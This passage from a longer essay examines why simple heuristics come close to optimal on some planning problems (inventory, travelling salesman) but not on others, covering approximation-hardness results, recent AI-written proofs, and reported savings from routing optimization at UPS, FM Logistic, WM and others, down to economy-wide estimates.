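Simple rules come close to the best plan in vehicle routing but often fall far short of it in job shop scheduling. Much of the difference comes from the problems themselves. In some problems, plans that differ slightly from the best one are almost as good. Others have so many good plans that a simple rule will almost certainly find one. In still others, one early mistake makes the whole plan much worse, or a plan that narrowly misses its goal is worth nothing.

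### A cost curve that is flat at the bottom

A shop that restocks a product has to decide how much to order at a time. Large orders mean fewer deliveries but more stock in storage. Suppose it sells D units a year at a steady rate, pays K for each order, and pays h to store one unit for a year. If it orders Q units at a time, it places D/Q orders a year and holds Q/2 units on average, so the yearly cost is

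C(Q) = K × D / Q + h × Q / 2

The cost is lowest where the two terms are equal, which gives the best order size:

Q* = √(2 × K × D / h)

Dividing C(Q) by C(Q*) cancels K, D and h:

C(Q) / C(Q*) = ½ × (Q/Q* + Q*/Q)

For example, if the shop sells 1,200 units a year, pays $50 per order and pays $3 a year to store a unit, the best order is 200 units, and ordering and storage cost $600 a year. Ordering 240 units, which is 20% too many, costs $610, or 1.7% more. Doubling the order to 400 costs $750, or 25% more, and so does halving it to 100.

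If the order size is wrong by a fraction e, the extra cost as a fraction of the lowest possible cost is e² / (2 × (1 + e)), or roughly half the square of the error when the error is small. Reducing the error from 20% to 10% saves about 1.2% of the lowest possible cost, but going from 10% to 5% saves only another 0.3%. Most smooth costs behave this way near their minimum because the curve is flat there.

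The shop doesn't need very good data either. The best order size grows with the square root of demand, so a forecast that is 44% too high makes the order only 20% too large.

Companies can use this flatness to keep their schedules simple. Suppose a company allows only order intervals of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 weeks and so on, so that deliveries of different products often fall in the same week. The ideal interval always lies between two of these, and the company picks the better one. The worst case is an ideal interval that is √2 times the shorter one, which makes it equally far from both. The cost ratio is then

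½ × (√2 + 1/√2) ≈ 1.061

The restriction raises costs by at most about 6%, and by about 2% on average if ideal intervals are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The shop in the example would ideally order every 8.7 weeks, and ordering every 8 weeks instead raises its costs by 0.3%.

### Learned policies against simple stock rules

Real demand is uncertain, so companies often use a *base-stock rule*: each time they order, they buy enough to bring the stock on hand and on order up to a fixed level. The best ordering rule is much harder to find when deliveries take time and customers who find an empty shelf buy elsewhere. Several research groups have tried *deep reinforcement learning* on such problems. They have a neural network choose the orders in simulation and gradually adjust it to lower the total cost.

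According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), an early benchmark study from 2022 showed that these networks could match strong inventory rules on some classic problems only after extensive tuning, and that specialized rules often beat them.

Later versions did better. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) tested a method at Amazon that needs almost no tuning. Unlike many earlier studies, it gave the network only the past sales data a company would really have, and trained it across many products at once. The method matched or beat the established rules on problems with lost sales, perishable goods and two suppliers. The policies it learned also had many of the features that theory predicts for optimal policies. On realistic demand that changed over time, choosing orders directly worked better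 than the usual practice of forecasting demand and then calculating an order.

DeepStock, a system Alibaba has used on its Tmall shopping platform, builds the shape of the base-stock rule into its network's training. This reduced the rounds of tuning that two standard learning algorithms needed to beat a competing method, from 17 to 11 for one and from 32 to 7 for the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that in use, DeepStock held less stock than Alibaba's already well-tuned system while serving customers equally well.

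A cost that is flat near a good stock level would explain these results, though none of the studies tests this directly. Flatness helps only if the rule has roughly the right form. The AI-written algorithm that saved 11% on a warehouse and its shops was compared with a rule whose fixed stock target was already tuned. Further tuning would have gained nothing, so the saving came from using a different kind of rule.

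### Many tours of almost the same length

A travelling salesman has no single quantity to adjust, but on a map most mistakes are cheap for a different reason. Take as the unit of distance the typical spacing between cities, meaning the square root of the area per city. On a large random map, the average distances from a city to its neighbours are:

- nearest neighbour: 0.50 units
- second nearest: 0.75 units
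- third nearest: 0.94 units
- tenth nearest: 1.76 units

The average link in an optimal tour is about 0.71 units long, so a tour of 10,000 cities is about 7,100 units long. Going to the wrong neighbour therefore usually wastes a fraction of a unit.

Fixing a mistake also adds little to a tour's length. If a tour misses a city, inserting it next to its nearest neighbour adds at most twice the distance between the two, because on a map a direct route is never longer than a detour. The added length averages at most one unit.

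Small local choices also combine into a huge number of good tours. Suppose an optimal tour of 10,000 cities has 100 places where a different arrangement would lengthen it by only 0.1 units. If these choices are independent, they produce 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, tours. Even the longest is only 10 units, or 0.14%, above the optimum, so a heuristic does well if it finds any of them.

Good tours of the same map also tend to share most of their links, so a heuristic can improve a tour without changing most of it. Johnson and McGeoch found that 2-opt made only 0.147 moves per city when it started from greedy tours of a million random cities. Each move removes two links, so at least 70% of the original links survived, yet the excess over the Held-Karp bound fell from 14.2% to 4.9%. The excess that remains after local search is harder to remove because each improvement is small and requires several changes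 at once.

### The best of many tries

The simplest way to use more computing time is to generate many plans and keep the best one, but the returns diminish steeply. The table shows how far above average the best plan is expected to be if each plan's quality is a random draw from a normal distribution.

| Number of tries | Best plan, in standard deviations above average | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
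|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.48 |

Under a normal distribution, about one draw in 3.5 million is more than five standard deviations above average, and about one in a billion is more than six. For large n, the expected best of n draws grows only about as fast as √(2 ln n).

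Gains shrink further on larger instances. The length of a long tour is the sum of many local choices, and good and bad luck in different parts of the map mostly cancel out. The spread between runs, as a percentage of tour length, therefore falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cities.

Johnson and McGeoch found that with 100 cities, the best of 100 runs of 2-opt is typically better than an average 3-opt tour. With 1,000 cities, the best of 100 2-opt runs is typically much worse than the worst of 100 3-opt runs.

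Suppose the standard deviation of 2-opt's excess is 1 percentage point at 100 cities. The best of 100 runs would then beat the average run by about 2.5 points, which is more than 3-opt's average lead of 2 points. At 1,000 cities the standard deviation would be about 0.32 points, and the best of 100 runs would beat the average by only 0.8. To make up 3-opt's lead of 1.8 points, a run would have to be 5.7 standard deviations better than average, which would take more than 100 million tries.

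The earlier experiment with Lin-Kernighan fits the same pattern. The gain from 1,000 separate runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.08 percentage points, so even the best of a million runs would still be about 1.6% above the bound. That is much worse than the result of applying 1,000 kicks to a single tour.

Extra tries are worth much more if quality has a *heavy tail* instead of a normal distribution, so that a few draws are far better than the rest. Suppose the chance of a draw being worth more than x falls in proportion to 1/x². Ten times as many tries then make the best draw about 3.2 times as valuable, however many tries there have already been. A heavy tail may describe the search for new drugs or new businesses better than the search for delivery routes.

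### Distances without a map

Small gaps on the travelling salesman problem depend heavily on the map. If every distance in the table is instead an independent random number between 0 and 1, simple methods do terribly. Johnson and McGeoch report these averages above the Held-Karp bound:

| Method | 100 cities | 1,000 cities | About 31,600 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy edge | 100% | 170% | 280% |
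| Nearest neighbour | 130% | 240% | 410% |
| Savings | 270% | 980% | 5,620% |
| 2-opt | 34% | 70% | 150% |
| 3-opt | 10% | 33% | 80% |

On these instances the Held-Karp bound is extremely close to the optimum, so a tour's gap above the bound is almost all excess length. 3-opt comes within about 3% of the bound on random maps, but its tours are 44% above the bound on the largest tables. A better search method could therefore shorten these tours a lot.

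A short calculation explains the figures for nearest neighbour. The optimal tour has an expected length of about 2.04, however many cities there are. When k cities are still unvisited, nearest neighbour takes the shortest of k random links, which has an average length of 1/(k + 1). Adding these up for all the steps, plus an average link of 0.5 to return home, gives:

- for 100 cities, a length of about 4.7, or 130% above the optimum
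- for 31,623 cities, a length of about 10.4, or 410% above the optimum

Both match the measured gaps. Most of the extra distance comes at the end, when hardly any cities are left to choose from. The last ten steps before the return home total 2.02 on average, about as long as the whole optimal tour.

On a map, nearest neighbour also runs out of nearby cities and sometimes has to make a long jump, but its gap stays at about 25% however large the map is. On a random table, the distances from A to B and from B to C put no limit on the distance from A to C, so a repair that adds little length may not exist. An average link in such a table is a quarter as long as the entire optimal tour.

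This probably also explains why the savings rule does so badly on random tables, although it beats nearest neighbour and greedy on maps. It chooses links largely by each city's distance from the hub, which is useful on a map but almost unrelated to the other distances in a random table. Its tours of 31,623 cities are about 117 units long. Around 230 links of average length would add up to that, so the rule could get more than 99% of its links right and still produce such a long tour.

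Johnson and McGeoch see no apparent practical relevance in random tables, which are best treated as an extreme case. Still, real problems can lack some of the structure of a map. For example, the time it takes to switch a machine from one product to another does not have to fit any geometry.

### When a plan that is nearly valid is useless

Every tour discussed so far has been a valid answer, and the tours have differed only in length. Many practical problems also have constraints that a plan must meet, and a plan that misses one even slightly can fail completely.

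The earlier example of five jobs on two machines shows the difference. The longest-first rule finishes them in 7 hours when 6 are enough. If the goal is to finish as early as possible, the rule has a gap of 17%. If the workshop must close after 6 hours, the same rule has found no valid schedule.

This happens with good software as well, as it did when LKH-3 found no valid plan for some of the XL vehicle routing instances.

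Finding a valid plan can be as hard as finding the best one. Suppose a traveller wants a round trip that visits each of 100 cities once, using only direct flights, but some pairs of cities have no direct flight. Let the distance between two cities be 1 if they have a direct flight and 1,000,000 if they don't. If such a trip exists, the shortest tour has length 100. If not, every tour is longer than 1,000,000. A heuristic guaranteed to stay within 1,000 times the optimum would find a tour of at most 100,000 whenever a trip existed, so we could always tell from its result whether one did.

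That yes-or-no question is NP-hard. As Johnson and McGeoch report, Sahni and Gonzalez proved in 1976 that, if P ≠ NP and the distances can be anything, no fast heuristic can guarantee a tour within even an exponential multiple of the shortest tour's length, where the multiple grows with the number of cities.

Relaxing a constraint doesn't always make a valid plan easier to find. Scheduling exams so that no student has two in the same slot is an example of what mathematicians call graph colouring. In September 2026 Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students published a theorem about this kind of problem. According to 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the theorem shows that finding a valid colouring with any fixed number of colours is NP-hard, even when one with three colours exists. A planner who is allowed 100 exam slots may therefore still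 have no fast method that always finds a timetable, even when one with three slots exists.

### Keys and proofs

On some problems, a nearly correct answer has no value. A 128-bit encryption key with 127 correct bits won't decrypt the message, and with a good cipher the output doesn't show that only one bit was wrong. Local search is useless on such problems because it can't distinguish a better guess from a worse one.

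Guessing a cipher's key faster hardly helps. At a trillion guesses a second, finding the key would take about 5 billion billion years on average, and a computer a million times faster would still need about 5 trillion years. Returns to computing speed are therefore close to zero over an enormous range. But someone who finds a mathematical flaw in the cipher might need very little guessing, so one good idea could solve the whole problem.

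Proofs are similar in that an argument with a gap doesn't prove the theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-written solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. According to *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026), the model solved under 10% of the problems it was given. For most of them it produced no solution worth publishing, and for the rest it answered an open question. Teams in the XL vehicle routing contest, some of which used AI-written components, shortened the starting plans by an average of only 0.085%. The AI systems were different, so this is not a controlled comparison, but no system could have shortened those plans by much.

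It is also hard to predict when an AI system will reach the level that an all-or-nothing task requires. In the blog post *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls writing in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of informal proofs. Less than five years later, AI models were finding the proofs themselves.

Improving a result can also bring little once it is good enough to settle a question. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 had to show that a certain calculation needs circuits of more than polynomial size. Anthropic's lower bound on the size is higher than OpenAI's, as Aaronson notes, but either bound is enough to prove the conjecture.

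### What approximation hardness rules out

Complexity theorists can prove that some gaps will never close completely, at least if P ≠ NP. An *approximation-hardness* theorem shows that no fast method can guarantee a solution within a certain ratio of the optimum on every instance. Most of the proofs use the same basic idea as the flights example. A researcher translates a hard yes-or-no question into an optimization problem whose optimum is much better if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no". Any method with a good enough guarantee would then answer the question.

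The most important recent result of this kind concerns *unique games*. In these puzzles, each variable takes one of a fixed number of colours, and each rule connects two variables so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve by picking a variable, trying each colour for it, and following the rules from there.

In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes extremely hard as soon as a few rules have to be broken. His *Unique Games Conjecture* states that for any small percentage, such as 1%, it is NP-hard with enough colours to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold together from one in which at most 1% can. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) says the puzzle can be very hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

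For years researchers had no firm consensus on whether Subhash Khot's conjecture was true, as Aaronson wrote in *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* after Khot won a major prize for the work. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof, along with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

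The conjecture matters for optimization because many other results depended on it. OpenAI's release also included direct proofs of several of those results, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the exact statements. One is about *vertex cover*, which is like placing cameras at as few junctions as possible so that every street has a camera at one or both ends.

Vertex cover is like placing the fewest cameras at street junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one end. A simple rule is to pick any unwatched street, put cameras at both ends, and repeat until every street is watched. No two of the streets it picks share a junction, so even the best plan needs at least one camera for each of them. The rule uses two, so it never needs more than twice the minimum. The new theorem shows that guaranteeing any fixed ratio below two is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time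 algorithm can have a substantially better guarantee than this rule.

*Max-Cut* is the problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Assigning each point to a group at random puts half the links between the groups on average. A cleverer method, by Goemans and Williamson, first relaxes the problem, much as the Held-Karp bound allows half-used links. It gives each point a direction in space instead of a group, and makes the directions of linked points as different as it can. It then picks a random plane through the centre and groups the points by which side of the plane their directions fall on.

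If two linked points have an angle θ between them, the plane separates them with probability θ/π, and the link counts for (1 − cos θ)/2 in the relaxed problem. The probability is always at least 0.878 times the relaxed value, with the worst case at an angle of about 134°, so on average the method cuts at least 87.8% as many links as the best possible split. Guaranteeing any higher fixed percentage is NP-hard if the unique games conjecture is true.

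Some problems have no such barrier. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed that for travelling salesman problems on points in the plane, fast methods can guarantee a tour within any fixed percentage of the optimum, even in the worst case. The running time rises steeply as the percentage falls.

### Limits for every intelligence, but not for every instance

These hardness results limit what algorithms can do, so they apply to a superhuman AI as much as to a human. A more intelligent designer could find a better algorithm, but not one that a correct theorem rules out. Most of the limits depend on P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. Fortnow believes it is true but does not expect to see a proof, and writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) that there are no good approaches to the question.

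The limits apply to everyone, so they are also little help in estimating how far an AI could surpass people. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's argument that machines could overtake humanity with heuristics that are imperfect but better than ours, without being able to solve every NP problem quickly.

Gwern also lists ways around worst-case hardness. A planner can accept a near-optimal answer, use a method that works well on the inputs that occur in practice, or change the problem. The theorems about vertex cover and Max-Cut don't rule out the second option. They show that any given fast method fails on some instances, but not that a delivery company or a factory will ever encounter those instances.

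On the travelling salesman problem, 2-opt does much better in tests than in the worst case. Johnson and McGeoch cite a theorem that, from a badly chosen starting tour of N cities, 2-opt can get stuck at a tour at least ¼ × √N times as long as the optimum, even when direct routes are never longer than detours. With a million cities, that is 250 times the optimum. On random maps of that size, starting from greedy tours, 2-opt averages 4.9% above the Held-Karp bound. The number of moves it needs can also grow exponentially with the number of cities in the worst case, but in these tests it needed fewer than one move for every five cities.

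A method with a better worst-case guarantee can perform worse in practice. Three simple ways of building a tour guarantee at most twice the optimal length, while the known guarantees for nearest neighbour, greedy and savings get worse as the number of cities grows. Yet in practice nearest neighbour, greedy and savings are faster and produce shorter tours.

Exact solving shows the same contrast. The best known exact algorithms for the general travelling salesman problem take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, which would be 2⁸¹⁹⁹⁸ steps for a tour of the 81,998 bars in South Korea. The actual computation took 44 years of processor time, or about 2⁶² steps at three billion steps a second.

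Disproving a worst-case limit can also have no practical effect. For decades many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an AI-written algorithm, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon after.

However, OpenAI's algorithm is faster only on inputs too large for any computer to store. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it searches through all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Fortnow predicts that no version of it will ever beat the solvers people already use. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that the result also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating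 a tour into 3-SAT takes too many variables.

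## What companies saved, and what one per cent is worth

When a company publishes a saving, it compares its new plan with its old one. The figure can therefore combine two very different steps, replacing manual planning with an optimizer and replacing a good optimizer with a better one.

Suppose a company's hand-made routes cost $120,000 a week and new software cuts this to $105,000. The company would announce a saving of 12.5% whether the cheapest possible routes cost $100,000 or $104,900, but better optimization could save at most another 4.8% in the first case and 0.1% in the second.

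### Where "5 to 20%" comes from

Papers on vehicle routing often say that computerized planning cuts transportation costs by 5 to 20%. The claim goes back at least to *The Vehicle Routing Problem* (Toth and Vigo, 2002), a standard reference book. Its opening paragraph says that many applications in North America and Europe have shown savings of this size, but it cites no study for the range and doesn't explain how anyone measured the savings.

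*A Computerized Vehicle Routing Application*, published in 1982, reports that the chemical company Du Pont cut delivery costs for a major product by over 15%. The project used routing software to assign more than 1,500 customers to about 50 routes.

But the range describes what companies gained when they first computerized their planning, in 2002 or earlier. A company that already uses routing software can't make that saving again. The range is also a share of transportation costs only, which Toth and Vigo put at 10 to 20% of the final cost of goods. Saving 5 to 20% of those costs would make the goods 0.5 to 4% cheaper.

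### UPS: seven miles per driver per day

UPS uses ORION to plan the order in which its 55,000 delivery drivers in the United States make their stops. The fullest account is *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017), by Holland, Levis and colleagues, who all worked for the company.

UPS already planned its routes carefully. Its engineers gave each small area a *base route*, a fixed path past every stretch of street, and kept it for two years or more. Drivers roughly followed it, but used their judgement to skip streets with no deliveries and to meet deadlines.

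In 2003 UPS began putting this system on computers, but did not yet optimize the order of stops. The software showed loaders which van and shelf each parcel belonged on, and gave drivers a list of stops in base-route order. By 2011 UPS estimated that these tools had helped cut its driving by 85 million miles a year.

ORION came on top of that. It takes the parcels already assigned to a van and looks for a cheaper order to deliver them, using local search methods that include a variant of Lin-Kernighan. Most of the distance it saves comes from avoiding second visits to the same neighbourhood and departing from the base route when that day's stops make it worthwhile.

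UPS expected ORION to save another 100 million miles a year once every driver used it. With 250 working days a year, that is

100,000,000 / (55,000 × 250) ≈ 7.3 miles per driver per day

A UPS executive gave a similar figure of 6 to 8 miles per route in Post & Parcel's *UPS to step up ORION deployment to boost emissions cuts*. Jack Levis, who co-wrote the paper, valued one mile per driver per day at $50 million a year, according to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*. At that rate, 7.3 miles would be worth about $364 million, within the $300 million to $400 million that Holland and colleagues expected. All of these numbers come from UPS, so their agreement shows only that the company's figures are consistent.

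Fuel accounts for less than half of the savings at UPS. The company expected to save 10 million gallons a year, which would cost $40 million even at $4 a gallon. The rest of the savings must come mainly from drivers' time.

### What ORION cost, and how UPS measured it

ORION cost $295 million to build and deploy. The number of drivers using it rose from 21 in 2008 to 268 in 2011, 7,150 in 2013 and 38,456 in 2015, and UPS expected all 55,000 to be using it by the end of 2016. About 700 people worked full-time on the rollout, because each route took about six days of preparation, including training and map corrections. By December 2015, more than a decade after UPS started work on the algorithms, ORION had saved a total of $320 million, slightly more than it cost.

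A finance unit with no stake in the project checked the savings. UPS also monitored each delivery centre before, during and after the switch, but Holland and colleagues describe no control group of centres that kept the old method.

UPS changed several things at once when it introduced ORION. Before a centre could switch, it had to update its time measurements and check its base routes. In the first test of a whole centre, with about 20 drivers in York, Pennsylvania, overall results improved only after the team had corrected the data and maps and trained the drivers. Centres also kept improving in their second year, partly because planners had learned from ORION how long each van's work would take and could divide the parcels better. So some of the saving comes from better data and better-informed people, and the paper doesn't separate this from the effect of the algorithm.

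The published figures also don't show how much room for improvement is left. Holland and colleagues call ORION a heuristic, admit that some drivers can do better, and report no optimality gap. Fortune's *The shortest distance between two points* (2014), however, says that ORION delivers "the optimal route" in about three seconds.

The percentage saved also depends on what we divide by. UPS's revenue in 2015 was $58 billion, of which 63% came from its US parcel business. The expected saving of $300 million to $400 million a year is about 0.8% to 1.1% of that business's revenue. The miles saved would be a larger share of total delivery miles, but the paper doesn't give that total. One member of the rollout team wrote of showing drivers 15% gains in stops per mile, but this is an anecdote about some centres, not an average.

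### FM Logistic: an algorithm replaces an algorithm

ORION mostly replaced human judgement, whereas FM Logistic already had an algorithm at a warehouse in Poland and used Google's AlphaEvolve to write a better one. *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale* (Klimowicz and Nawalgaria, 2026) describes the project. Klimowicz works for FM Logistic and Nawalgaria for Google.

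The warehouse has over 17,700 picking locations, and up to several dozen operators drive around it on electric trucks collecting cartons. The software has to decide which orders go on the same tour as well as the path. The old rule made these decisions one step at a time, taking whatever looked best at that moment. AlphaEvolve started from this rule and made three main changes:

- The old rule started a tour at the single location that the most orders had in common. The new one starts from a dense cluster of items.
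- The new rule first discards unsuitable orders with a quick check. It then simulates the exact distance for only the best remaining candidates, which keeps it fast enough for live use.
- If the new rule can't fill a truck efficiently around a starting point, it puts the orders back in the pool for a later tour.

Klimowicz and Nawalgaria report that routing efficiency improved by 10.4% and travel fell by over 15,000 km a year. Step-by-step rules often leave a lot of room for improvement, as the savings rule does in vehicle routing, though FM Logistic's chief information officer describes the old method as "already highly optimized". Nobody reports running a specialist solver on the same warehouse, so we can't tell how much of the gain any good replacement would have achieved without an AI designer.

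AlphaEvolve scored thousands of candidate programs on 60 tours, which covered just over an hour of work. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria don't say whether the 10.4% comes from those tours or from the working warehouse, where the new rule now runs, and they describe no control group. If it comes from those tours, it is probably too high, because part of the best score among thousands of programs will be luck.

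A large percentage saving can also be a small amount. If 15,000 km is 10.4% of the distance, the trucks were covering about 144,000 km a year. Assuming an average speed of 10 km/h, the new rule saves about 1,500 hours of driving a year, less than one full-time job.

### Airline crews

Airline crew costs are unusual because they have a simple lower bound. An airline has to pay its crews at least for the hours they fly. It may also pay them for long waits between flights, for travelling as passengers to where their next flight starts, and for nights away from home. A better schedule can reduce only these extras.

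Suppose an airline pays its crews for 105 hours for every 100 hours flown. No schedule can bring the paid hours below 100, so a better schedule can cut them by at most 5/105, or 4.8%. The true limit is probably lower, because some waiting is unavoidable with a fixed timetable. If the airline gets down to 101 paid hours, less than 1% is left to save.

Lufthansa's recent published savings come from a related task, repairing the schedule after delays and breakdowns. A system the airline group built with Google reassigns aircraft, crews and passengers together. According to Lustig, Pekgün and Chari (2026), in *Introduction*, it has made more than 220,000 decisions over about 1,000 days at Swiss, one of the group's airlines, and saves €12 million a year. That works out at roughly €150 per decision. Flying time is not a useful measure here, since much of the cost of a disruption has nothing to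 do with crew pay. Lustig and colleagues mention neither a control group nor an estimate of the best possible repair.

### Recent award finalists

Lufthansa was a finalist for the Franz Edelman Award, the best-known prize for operations research in actual use. INFORMS (2026), the professional body that runs it, has since announced another six finalists. Four cases from the two years give an idea of the sums involved:

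| Organization | What it plans | Old method | Reported gain | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WM | Industrial waste collection in North America | Planners working by hand | 1.24% more efficient than the year before; $11 million a year | Lustig and colleagues |
| Swiss (Lufthansa) | Schedule repairs | Not stated | €12 million a year | Lustig and colleagues |
| ECCO | Deliveries to 536 shoe shops | Manual ordering | 1.09% of key operating costs; several million euros a year | INFORMS |
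| India's food distribution department | Moving subsidized food | Not stated | An estimated 2.5 billion rupees a year | INFORMS |

The Indian programme serves more than 810 million people, so its saving is about 3 rupees per person per year.

The organizations report these figures themselves, but academics and practitioners check them for the competition. They question each team, the people who use its system and their managers, then report to the committee that chooses the finalists. This should catch invented savings, but it can't replace a control group, and none of these four summaries mentions one. Chewy, an online pet shop and another 2026 finalist, comes closest. INFORMS says that causal analysis confirmed Chewy's gains, meaning that someone tried to separate the system's effect from everything else that changed, but INFORMS gives no percentage.

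At WM, even the switch from manual planning saved little. Pillutla, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Dynamic Route Optimization and Automation of Industrial Routes at WM* that more than 150 planners used to spend four to five hours a day drawing up routes for about 22,000 jobs. The new software repeatedly removes and reassigns jobs, as many vehicle routing solvers do, and runs for 15 to 60 minutes. Pillutla and colleagues chose these time limits after checking how soon the software came within 1% of the best plan from much longer runs, though they note that those plans aren't proven optimal.

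WM's efficiency, measured in jobs per hour, rose by 1.24%, far below the 5 to 20% range. One likely reason is that most trucks can carry only one container at a time. A driver has to take a full container to a landfill whatever the order of the jobs, so the plan affects only part of the working day. The 2024 figure also includes months when some sites didn't yet have the software, because the rollout finished in the third quarter. And the measure leaves out any time the planners saved.

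Lustig and colleagues add that these gains contributed to a rise of 1.57 percentage points in the operating margin. At least a fifth of that rise must have come from something else, perhaps better prices. A 1.24% rise in jobs per hour means about 1.2% fewer hours for the same work. If that saving is worth $11 million, the hours cost about $900 million a year. Revenue must be higher than that for the business to make a profit, so the $11 million adds at most 1.2 percentage points to the margin.

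### The projects nobody hears about

Published savings are a biased sample, because companies seldom write papers about software they paid for and abandoned. UPS's first version of ORION failed in road tests. WM twice failed to introduce route optimization before succeeding with the same trucks. We know about these failures only because both companies later succeeded and described the earlier attempts in their papers.

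INFORMS says that Edelman finalists and winners have generated more than $431 billion in documented value since 1972. There is no matching total for projects that cost money and saved nothing, so this figure can't show what a company should expect from a new project.

The bias doesn't necessarily favour large percentages, because the judges who pick the winner consider total impact, technical novelty, the difficulty of the obstacles and whether others could use the work. A company with billions in costs can reach the final by saving 1%, while a small firm that saves 15% on running three vans will probably never enter. The average company's percentage saving could be larger than WM's or ECCO's, but counting failed projects would certainly lower the average return on the money spent.

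### Why 1% matters so much to a company

A small saving can greatly increase the profits of a company with a thin margin. Suppose a shop takes in $100 and spends $98, of which $10 goes on delivery. Its profit is $2. If better routes cut the delivery bill by 5%, the shop saves 50 cents and its profit rises by 25%. If it could cut all its costs by 1%, it would save 98 cents and its profit would rise by 49%.

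In general, the percentage rise in profit is

(cost share × saving) / profit margin

where the cost share is the affected cost as a share of revenue. With a 20% margin, the same 5% cut in delivery costs would raise the shop's profit by only 2.5%. UPS is somewhere in between. In 2015 it made a net profit of $4.8 billion, or about 8% of revenue. The expected savings from ORION, before tax, are equivalent to 6 to 8% of that profit.

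The company may not keep the extra profit for long. If its rivals install similar software, competition will push prices down, and customers will get most of the saving.

A small advantage can also help a company take business from its competitors. Sport offers an extreme example. USA Cycling won the 2025 Edelman Award for using optimization and wind-tunnel tests to choose the riders for its women's pursuit team, their order and when they should change places. The team finished sixth at the 2023 world championships. In 2024 it rode about eight seconds faster, or roughly 3%, and won Olympic gold. This was a huge gain for the team, but another team had to miss out on gold. Similarly, a delivery firm that becomes 1% cheaper and wins a big contract from a competitor gains far more than the economy does.

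### From one company to the economy

To estimate the effect on a whole economy, economists often use *Hulten's rule*, named after the economist Charles Hulten. For a cost saving, a simple version is

percentage gain in GDP ≈ cost as a share of GDP × percentage saving

If a country spends a tenth of its GDP on some activity and learns to do it with 5% fewer resources, it frees resources worth 0.5% of GDP. If the freed workers, vehicles and fuel produce as much value elsewhere as they used to cost, GDP rises by about 0.5%. It rises by less if some of the workers can't find other jobs.

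For logistics, the latest cost share comes from an annual industry study that the consultancy Kearney writes for the Council of Supply Chain Management Professionals. According to FreightWaves' *2026 State of Logistics Report* (2026), US businesses spent $2.4 trillion on logistics in 2025, or 7.8% of GDP. A 5% saving would therefore be worth

- 5% × $2.4 trillion = $120 billion a year
- 5% × 7.8% = 0.39% of GDP

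The previous edition of the study put costs at $2.6 trillion, or 8.7% of GDP, according to AASHTO Journal's *State of Logistics*. Most of the apparent drop since then must come from a revision of the older figures, because SCDigest, a trade publication, reports that costs fell only 1%, from $2.43 trillion in 2024 to $2.40 trillion in 2025. With the earlier share, a 5% saving would be worth 0.44% of GDP, so the revision makes little difference to the argument.

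Worldwide the sums are larger. Wu puts global logistics costs above $11 trillion in 2023, and 5% of that is more than $550 billion.

A 5% saving across all of logistics is probably generous. The total includes warehouses and the cost of holding stock, which better delivery routes hardly affect, and many companies already use optimization software. On the largest vehicle routing benchmark, a perfect optimizer could save only about 0.1% more than the best existing solver. If the same were true of all US logistics, perfect planning would be worth $2.4 billion a year, or 0.008% of GDP. The actual figure must be higher, because most companies don't use the best solver and many problems are harder than these benchmarks. How much higher depends mainly on how far ordinary companies are from the best available methods, and none of the cases above measures this.

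Hulten's rule is an approximation for small changes, because it doesn't account for companies buying more logistics when it gets cheaper. If they kept spending the same share of their money on logistics, a 5% cut in its cost would raise GDP by 0.40% instead of 0.39%. A 50% cut would raise it by 5.6%, compared with 3.9% under the rule. So the rule works well for savings of a few per cent but would understate the effect of making logistics much cheaper.

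### A higher level, not faster growth

A company that shortens its routes by 5% saves that distance every year from then on, but its costs fall only once and then stay at the lower level.

The same is true of GDP. If the US economy grows by 2% a year, a gain of 0.39% is equivalent to about ten weeks of ordinary growth, and the economy would reach every later level of output that much sooner. If companies took ten years to adopt the new methods, annual growth would be about 0.04 percentage points higher during that decade and would then return to its old rate.

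To keep growth 0.39 points higher, planners would have to find a new 5% saving every year. After 14 years they would have cut logistics costs by more than half. A company with 5% headroom can't do that by finding better plans for the same deliveries, because after the first year it would already have the best plan.

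## When the data or the model is wrong

An optimality gap applies only to the problem as stated. If that problem differs from the real one, a plan that the software reports as 0.1% from optimal can be several per cent from optimal in practice.

Suppose a firm has 90 customers, who each order 10 crates on average, and vans that hold 100 crates. Planning with these averages, a solver gives ten customers to each of nine vans and finds the shortest possible routes, 540 km in total. But orders vary from day to day, with a standard deviation of 2 crates per customer, so each van has about a 50% chance of having more crates to deliver than it can hold. If every overload requires an extra 20 km trip, the nine vans drive about 630 km on an average day.

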